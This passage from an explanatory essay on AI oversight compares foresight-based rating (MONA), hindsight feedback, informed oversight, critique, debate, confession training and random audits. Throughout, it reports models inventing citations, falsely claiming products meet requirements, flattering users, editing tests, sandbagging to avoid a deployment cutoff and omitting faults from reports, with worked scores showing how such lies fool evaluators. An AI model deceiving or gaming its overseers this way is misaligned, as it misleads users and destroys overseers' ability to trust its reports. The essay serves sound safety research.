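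### Which tactics foresight catches

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve sycophancy, because the whole hack happens within a single reply. A far-sighted rating can still discourage some flattery, but only if the evaluator can predict its likely consequences.

| | The evaluator can recognize the problem | The evaluator can't recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| **Immediate harm** | A companion makes a user feel guilty for saying goodnight. An ordinary rating from someone else can penalize this. | The assistant says a transfer has gone through when it hasn't. Foresight doesn't help. |
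| **Delayed harm** | The assistant praises a plan to borrow against a house for a bet. Foresight helps. | The assistant invents a source to show that a loan has no repayment fee. Foresight doesn't help and can make things worse. |

The customer who wants to borrow against her house rates encouragement 9 and a warning 3. A bank employee then adjusts her ratings based on his forecast. He expects the bet to ruin her, so he subtracts 8 points from encouragement and adds 2 to the warning. The warning now scores 5 and encouragement scores 1.

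This works because he can see the danger and doesn't share her wish to hear a yes. If she had made the forecast herself, she might have predicted a big win. A sycophantic answer about a quarrel with a friend is harder for him to judge, because he knows only her side.

### When the agent corrupts the forecast

The last case in the table is worse, because the lie changes the forecast itself. Suppose the customer rates the answers to the loan question as before, and the employee again adds his forecast. If he knows the bank's terms, he expects the invented source to cost her an unexpected fee, but if he believes the citation, he expects her to repay early and save money.

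| Answer | Customer's rating | Total if the employee knows the terms | Total if he believes the citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 7 | 7 + 1 = 8 | 7 + 1 = 8 |
| Invented source | 9 | 9 − 6 = 3 | 9 + 4 = 13 |

Forecasting an answer's consequences removes the incentive to lie if the evaluator is informed. But when the lie has deceived the evaluator, forecasting raises the lie's lead from 2 points to 5, because the false belief now earns points for making both the answer and its consequences look good.

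A forecast is also harder to check than a result. Anyone can see a month later whether the customer paid a fee, but when the employee rates the agent, he has only his beliefs about what will happen, and the agent may have supplied some of them. The more the score depends on the employee's forecast, the more the agent can gain by changing those beliefs.

The obvious way to improve the evaluator's forecast is to let the agent explain why its action is a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues allow this because an explanation can help him see the value of a plan he wouldn't have thought of. They warn that it can also make single-step hacking more likely. An honest agent can use its explanation to show him the relevant clause, but a dishonest one can describe a clause that doesn't exist.

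Filan put an extreme case to Lindner in which an AI system invents a chemical that makes people feel pleasantly woozy. The evaluator imagines taking it and giving a thumbs-up while woozy, and treats that as a reason to approve now. Training would then favor slightly stronger versions. Lindner had no argument that MONA would prevent this. He suggested that someone who watched a simulation of herself taking the drug would be more skeptical than someone who had already taken it. That seems right for a drug, because she can see what is distorting her judgment, but a false citation distorts it without any visible sign.

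### People outside the evaluation

An evaluator's foresight can even encourage an agent to deceive a counterparty. In the negotiation over books, a hat and balls, an evaluator who rates each message by the deal she expects may see the agent's feigned interest in the books as a clever opening. If she predicts a deal worth 10 after the pretense and 8 after an honest message, she will rate the pretense higher, and the agent will again have the incentive to deceive that myopia had removed.

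She could deduct more than 2 points for misleading the supplier, but only if she cares about honesty toward suppliers. She might also deduct points for the trust the company could lose in later deals with this supplier, but that doesn't protect a stranger the company will never deal with again.

The applicants in the loan experiment also had no say in the agent's score. The monitor penalized references to nationality because the developers had decided that using it was wrong. An evaluator who cared only about predicting the correct decision would have approved of a summary that stated the applicant's nationality openly.

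### Rating advice after a simulated outcome

Another approach is to give the evaluator hindsight. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on feedback given after a simulated outcome. Their main setting was an online shop with three products to choose from. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the shopper, decided what to buy and compared the service it received in two conversations.

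In ordinary training, the simulated shopper gave feedback right after the conversation. In hindsight training, a model first simulated what happened after the purchase, such as whether the television had the 8K resolution the shopper needed. This simulation didn't use the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot couldn't improve the simulated outcome by praising a product.

The researchers also measured how well each purchase served the shopper. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the shopper's requirement scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

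With immediate feedback, a small Llama 2 chatbot reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average value of its customers' decisions fell to −0.71. It had learned to claim that products met requirements they didn't meet. With hindsight feedback, the rating was only 0.41, but the value rose to 0.18. The value was still 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, though less accurately, so the advantage doesn't depend on having a much better model to predict results.

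Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a Llama 3 chatbot with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and participants rated the service again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
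| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants first gave the chatbots almost the same ratings, although one had served people far worse. They couldn't yet tell good advice from bad, and this is when ordinary training would have collected their ratings.

The shop suits this method unusually well. Each shopper had a clear requirement, and a single fact settled whether the product met it. There is often no such fact to reveal when someone asks whether they were right to quarrel with a friend. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower scores are better, hindsight training lowered the Llama 3 model's score only from 0.685 to 0.667.

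### Choosing between foresight and hindsight

Scoring an agent on outcomes can expose a lie that fooled the evaluator, but it also gives the agent a reason to manipulate those outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues raise this objection to hindsight feedback, citing their loan experiment, where the hack returned as soon as approval depended on later decisions. They prefer to keep relying on the evaluator's foresight and find other solutions to single-step hacks such as sycophancy.

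Differences between the two experiments make the choice less stark. In the shop, the outcome depended on a feature of the television, which the chatbot couldn't change. In the loan experiment, the outcome was another model's decision, which the agent could influence, and the score rewarded using nationality, which the developers had tried to prevent. Hindsight seems best suited to advice that someone can check against fixed facts, and it is much riskier on long tasks where the agent can change what the evaluator later measures.

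Even in a shop, the agent can influence which outcomes the rater sees. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating. A chatbot could therefore avoid exposure by wrongly telling people no product suited them, much as the simulated booking assistant learned to talk users out of booking. If the simulation covered only the first month, a chatbot could also gain by recommending products that break in the second. A longer simulation would catch those failures, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated chains of events are harder to simulate well.

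Neither experiment tested foresight and hindsight on the same task. A useful comparison would include some lies that the facts expose and some results that the agent can arrange, and would measure how often each kind of feedback rewards them.

### Lost performance

Even when the evaluator is honest and careful, MONA's agents don't learn good strategies if the evaluator can't see their value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players and later proved brilliant. An evaluator who rated it in advance would probably have rated it low.

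Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this example overstates the drawback, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Some of the opening moves that Go programs discovered are better examples, since people had to look about ten moves ahead to see why they worked. He suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgment and measuring how far it could surpass the amateur.

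If approval accurately predicts how well an expert would do after each action, the MONA agent provably performs at least as well as the expert, because at every step it picks the option from which the expert would do best. If approval instead predicts how well a perfect player would do, the agent is also perfect. These proofs assume accurate forecasts, so they don't cover an evaluator whom the agent has misled. Lindner's more practical argument for expecting some improvement was that he often recognizes an excellent research proposal he would never have thought of.

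A reader of a blog post by Farquhar and colleagues asked why companies weren't already using MONA if it worked so well. One of the researchers replied that ordinary training usually earns more of the reward developers measure, and that there was too little serious reward hacking at the time to justify giving that up. In early 2025, the team advised monitoring existing systems more closely before resorting to MONA, and developing the method for far more capable ones.

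Another reader suspected that an AI evaluator might do just as well by choosing the actions itself. The researcher replied that the agents' true scores had risen during training, so they had learned something they couldn't do at the start. This was less clear in the coding experiment, where the instruction to program badly had made the agent weaker than its grader.

### Actions that only look good

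The objection that came closest to describing manipulation was from a reader who imagined training an agent to use a computer, with AI judges rating every action. The reader asked whether the agent would learn to take actions that impressed the judges but accomplished nothing.

The researcher who replied expected a fairly weak agent to be inefficient but not useless. For example, if an agent is booking a restaurant table and the evaluator carelessly approves a click on "Menu", she can see at the next step that it is on the wrong page and approve going back and then clicking "Book". He also recommended showing the evaluator the immediate result of each action, which he thought would prevent many simple mistakes without giving up much safety.

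Another member of the team argued that even if people can be fooled about a single step, they are clearly easier to fool about the result of a task that takes weeks. This is a good reason to prefer MONA to rewarding only the final result, but it doesn't make any single rating trustworthy. The booking example works because the mistake shows up on the next screen. When the bank's assistant cites an invented section, the employee may next see a customer's thanks for the good news, with no sign of the mistake.

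## Giving the evaluator more information, and rewarding honesty directly

The bank employee believed the source, but he would have rejected it if he had known that the assistant made it up. The assistant had this information when it wrote the answer. Developers can try to get such information to the evaluator, or they can reward the assistant separately for disclosing it.

### Informed oversight

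Christiano calls a setup "informed oversight" when the evaluator knows whatever the agent knows that bears on its action. The evaluator doesn't have to understand everything that happens inside the model. The employee needs to know that the assistant made up the section, but not how it chose each word.

An overseer who is more capable than the agent can still be fooled if he lacks information the agent has. Christiano gives the example of an agent that developers train to produce original art. The agent copies an obscure painting, and the overseer rates the copy highly because he has never seen the original, even if he is a far better judge of art than the agent. If the agent looked up the painting while it worked, developers can check what it looked at, but if it memorized the painting during training, Christiano thinks they would need new techniques to access that information.

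Asking an agent to justify itself works for some tasks but not for detecting deception, as Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains. An agent that solves a sudoku can show the completed grid, which anyone can check. If an agent hides a message in ordinary text, the decoded message is a short proof that it did so, but there is no short proof that a text contains no hidden message. Similarly, showing the original next to the copy proves plagiarism, but no comparably short proof shows that no original exists. An honest agent therefore can't prove its honesty, and a dishonest agent has no reason to supply the evidence against itself.

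Wei Dai asked Christiano why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action he didn't understand, or have the agent explain its reasons. Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, so an agent that avoided them all would be less capable than its competitors. Almost any action also has some consequences the overseer understands and others he doesn't, so he can't classify whole actions by whether he understands them.

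Christiano also found explanations inadequate. The overseer sometimes needs to hear why an action is bad, but the agent that proposed it has no incentive to explain. An agent may also know something only as a complicated pattern in its training data, which a hint can't convey.

Dai then suggested that the overseer could observe whether an action works. Christiano answered that the action might only seem to work, and the agent might know why. For example, if he rewards an agent whenever his computers appear safe from attack, it may disable whatever would have revealed an attack. Dai pointed out that people run the same risk when they decide for themselves, since someone with a faulty detector may keep whichever defense happens to stop it from going off. That is true, but training tries far more options than a person could, and Christiano considers any powerful search dangerous for this reason.

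Current agents' reports on their own work are a poor substitute for checking it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, the agent's report was misleading in 59–96% of the incomplete runs, because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

Developers could reward the agent for explaining itself by adding a bonus for an informative explanation to the overseer's rating of the action. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that a good explanation sometimes lowers the rating. Suppose the bonus is 3 points. An assistant that invents a source gets a 9 if it says nothing. If it admits the invention, its rating drops to 3 and its total is 6. A candid answer with a full explanation totals 11, because the explanation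 shows the employee the answer's true value of 8. But an invented source with an equally impressive false explanation scores highest, because it keeps the 9 and earns the bonus, for a total of 12.

### Paying a second model to find the fault

An evaluator can also get the missing information from a second model that gains by revealing what the first has a reason to hide. In critique, one model answers and another earns its reward by pointing out what is wrong with the answer. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner.

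A critic can greatly improve on random checks. In the earlier example, a rater with time to check 4 of 37 claims found the one invented claim 11% of the time. If a critic correctly identifies the invented claim for her in 60% of cases, she finds it at least 60% of the time, far above the 25% detection threshold.

The critic can also mislead the rater. If it is rewarded whenever she accepts a criticism, it gains from inventing faults as well as from finding real ones. If it persuades her to reject half of all honest answers, the share of fakes it must expose to deter the assistant rises to 62.5%, so exposing 60% is no longer enough. Developers therefore have to reward the critic for being right. That is easier than judging the whole answer only if the rater can check the specific fault the critic names.

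A critic may also have the same blind spots as the model it criticizes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimization concentrates an agent's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, and that shared weights, data and training may make AI systems' outputs more correlated than people's. If the assistant has learned something false about repayment fees, a second copy of it won't flag the error.

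### Debate experiments

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can question the adviser. In the standard version, they assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the adviser is right half the time. This makes consultancy easy for debate to beat, since few real advisers pick a side at random.

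Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used stories from QuALITY, the dataset in Wen and colleagues' reading task, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. Without help, model judges picked the right answer 48% of the time and human judges 60%. With a debate to read, they were right 76% and 88% of the time. Judges were also more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and their accuracy rose when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

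Verified quotations probably helped the judges a lot. Software checked each quotation against the story and marked the exact matches, so judges had some evidence that neither debater could fake. The invented quotations that fooled Wen and colleagues' raters would have failed this check. A debater could still quote a real sentence out of context, but its opponent could quote the sentences around it.

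Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested more kinds of tasks, including mathematics and coding, with weaker models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the researchers assigned the adviser's side at random. Judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text the judges couldn't see, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. When the models could choose which answer to defend, as an assistant normally does, judges still accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

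The models in both studies are now old. Engels and colleagues have since made less encouraging projections, in which a judge 400 Elo points behind the debaters does little better than guessing.

### When debate favors the better persuader

Debate helps the honest side when that side can point to something the judge can check. In the loan example, an opponent can say that the cited section doesn't exist, and the judge can look it up. When the question is whether someone was right to quarrel with a friend, there may be nothing the judge can check, so the more appealing argument is likely to win.

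A dishonest debater can also use complexity to protect itself on factual questions. It can spread an argument over so many steps that its opponent suspects a mistake but can't find it in time. To the judge, the opponent's objection then looks the same as a weak objection to a sound argument.

A similar problem arises when one debater is stronger than the other, because the stronger one may win whichever side it defends. Developers can make the debaters more equal by using two copies of one model, but the copies share blind spots.

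Debaters trained on the judge's verdicts are still trained on approval. Each debater's reward includes the judge's errors, just as the assistant's rating included the evaluator's. Debate reduces this problem only as far as the opponent can expose those errors. It also requires at least two models for each answer and a judge with time to read the arguments.

### Scoring honesty separately

Some agents recognize what they have done wrong. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which agents cheated on a test. In 97% of them, the agent recognized the conflict between the test and the specification in its reasoning, and in 35% it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. What the agents then told the user varied widely by model.

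OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward disclosure. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, a "confession", after its answer. The confession lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. That score has no effect on the reward for the answer, and nothing the model admits counts against it.

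Admitting a fault shouldn't lower the score for the answer, because the penalty can make lying score higher than confessing. Suppose the assistant has already scored 9 for its answer with the invented source. An honest confession earns 1 more point, and a false denial earns 0.5 on average because it fools the honesty judge half the time. If confessing doesn't affect the answer's score, the assistant totals 10 by confessing and averages 9.5 by denying. If developers take 6 points off the answer whenever the assistant confesses, confessing brings the total to 4, while denying still averages 9.5.

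Scoring the confession separately from the answer removes the model's reason to hide a fault, but the model can still gain by committing one. In this example, a candid answer with an honest report scores 8 in total, less than an answer with an invented source and a confession. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it. If developers used confessions to penalize answers during training, the model would again have an incentive to deny its faults. They can more safely use a confession to fix whatever rewarded the fault, for instance by having the grader look up citations.

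### What the confession tests measured

In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, OpenAI found that the model disobeyed instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model obeyed, so the share of disobedience it failed to confess is higher. If it had disobeyed in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those. OpenAI says most failures to confess came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't detect its mistake.

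A more demanding experiment used a judge that was easy to fool. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training continued, the judge missed more of the faulty answers. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

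In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty was the easiest way to earn the confession reward. For example, if a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, cheating earns more reward for the answer. If a false confession would also fool the judge half the time, an honest one still earns more reward as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. An honest confession should easily meet that threshold if the model can show exactly how it cheated, because checking a fault the model has pointed out is easier than searching for every possible fault.

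They also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. After the training, when the model had misbehaved, it was much more likely to say that it had broken a specific instruction than that it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), in which the model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. It often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it did so to stay below the limit.

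OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept because it used relatively little computation and data. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about the faults developers ask about but leave out any they didn't think to ask about. For example, an assistant that checks its answer against the bank's instructions might confess to the invented source but not to a misleadingly confident tone.

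### How the honesty judge could be misled

The argument for confessions depends on the judge accepting honest ones more often than false ones. This is less likely when a fault is hard to notice and hard to explain. Suppose a judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing subtle tampering, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest account of it and marking the confession as inaccurate. The judge would then accept an honest confession 95% of the time and one that omits the tampering 99.9% of the time. The model could also admit a few trivial faults to make its confession look thorough.

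The OpenAI team has been exploring judges with more computing time than the model they judge, and heavy penalties for confessions that omit tampering. These penalties have the same weakness as before. With these figures, the penalty would have to be about 49 times the normal confession reward, and no penalty works if the judge never detects the omission.

Training may also teach a model to report what the judge would consider a fault instead of the faults the model knows about. The two kinds of report earn the same score on faults the judge can recognize, but predicting the judge's opinion can earn more on faults the judge would miss or misunderstand. Developers could counter this by planting hidden ways to cheat in training tasks, so they can reward a confession even when the judge wouldn't have found the fault. But the model might learn to confess only to the kinds of cheating that developers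 set up.

### Other ways to get an honest report

Confession training changes the same model that writes the answers, so it could affect the quality of the model's ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training an honest persona in an adapter, a small add-on that stays off while the main model writes its answers. *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026), a later paper from OpenAI, trains agents to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehave.

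Asking a model for a report without training it to be honest in that report takes less work, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a record that a model filled in while writing its answer. The record mirrored the answer, so a reader would have learned little more from it. This was a single case study. The paper also cites work by Guo and colleagues in which a specific instruction to report problems reduced deceptive reports about failed tools.

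*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) gave agents a channel for reporting defects to someone else. Agents that edited the files used to test their work rarely disclosed this where they could be held accountable. But 30 of the 35 edits made without the channel accompanied a correct solution, so most of these agents had not used the edit to pass off bad work.

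### Independent raters, time, delay and audits

Developers can also make the ratings themselves more reliable without adding a debate or a confession.

| Measure | Main cost | Remaining opening |
|---|---|---|
| Raters other than the user | Wages, and less knowledge of the user's situation | Tricks that work on most people, such as false citations |
| More time to check | Fewer ratings for the same money | A pleasing tone, and claims nobody can check |
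| Ratings after the outcome | Slower training, and no rating from users who don't return | Lies that stay hidden, and outcomes the agent can influence |
| Random audits | Experts' time | Faults that the auditors can't recognize |

Independent raters help most against flattery, because they have no stake in being told they are right. In Sharma and colleagues' 2023 study, raters usually preferred a well-explained correction. But independent raters can still miss subtle harm, as the AI model that vetoed conversations did in the user-feedback experiments.

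There is less evidence that giving raters more time helps. Wen and colleagues' programmers used most of their ten minutes per program and still approved nearly half of the trained model's incorrect programs. The experiment didn't test whether they would have caught more errors with a longer limit. More time would clearly help raters catch the invented source, because anyone can look it up.

Delayed ratings work when evaluators learn the truth before rating, as the shoppers did in the hindsight experiment. Delay helps little otherwise, since Claude's users still gave above-average ratings when they had visibly adopted a false belief.

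Large penalties can deter deception even if random audits rarely detect it. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, assumes that developers can describe a set of hints that always includes at least one that would expose the deception. For the copied painting, the set could be all the artworks the model trained on. If there are 1,000 of them and the overseer sees one at random, the chance of seeing the original is 1 in 1,000. If undetected copying gains 2 points, the penalty for being caught would have to exceed 1,998 points to deter it.

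Saunders also assumes that the agent understands this scheme correctly and so can work out that copying lowers its expected score. A model that learns only from the scores it receives may need to be penalized before it learns this, and after copying 500 paintings it has only a 39% chance of having been penalized at least once.

More frequent audits with smaller penalties are therefore more practical. In a training run like Baldo and colleagues', with over 100,000 replies, auditing a fifth of them for five minutes each would take about 1,700 hours. If the auditors recognized 60% of the invented sources they saw, they would catch 12% of all invented sources. If each one caught received a final score of −10, replies with invented sources would average 6.7 points, just below the candid answer's 7. These audits would not deter lies that the auditors also believed.
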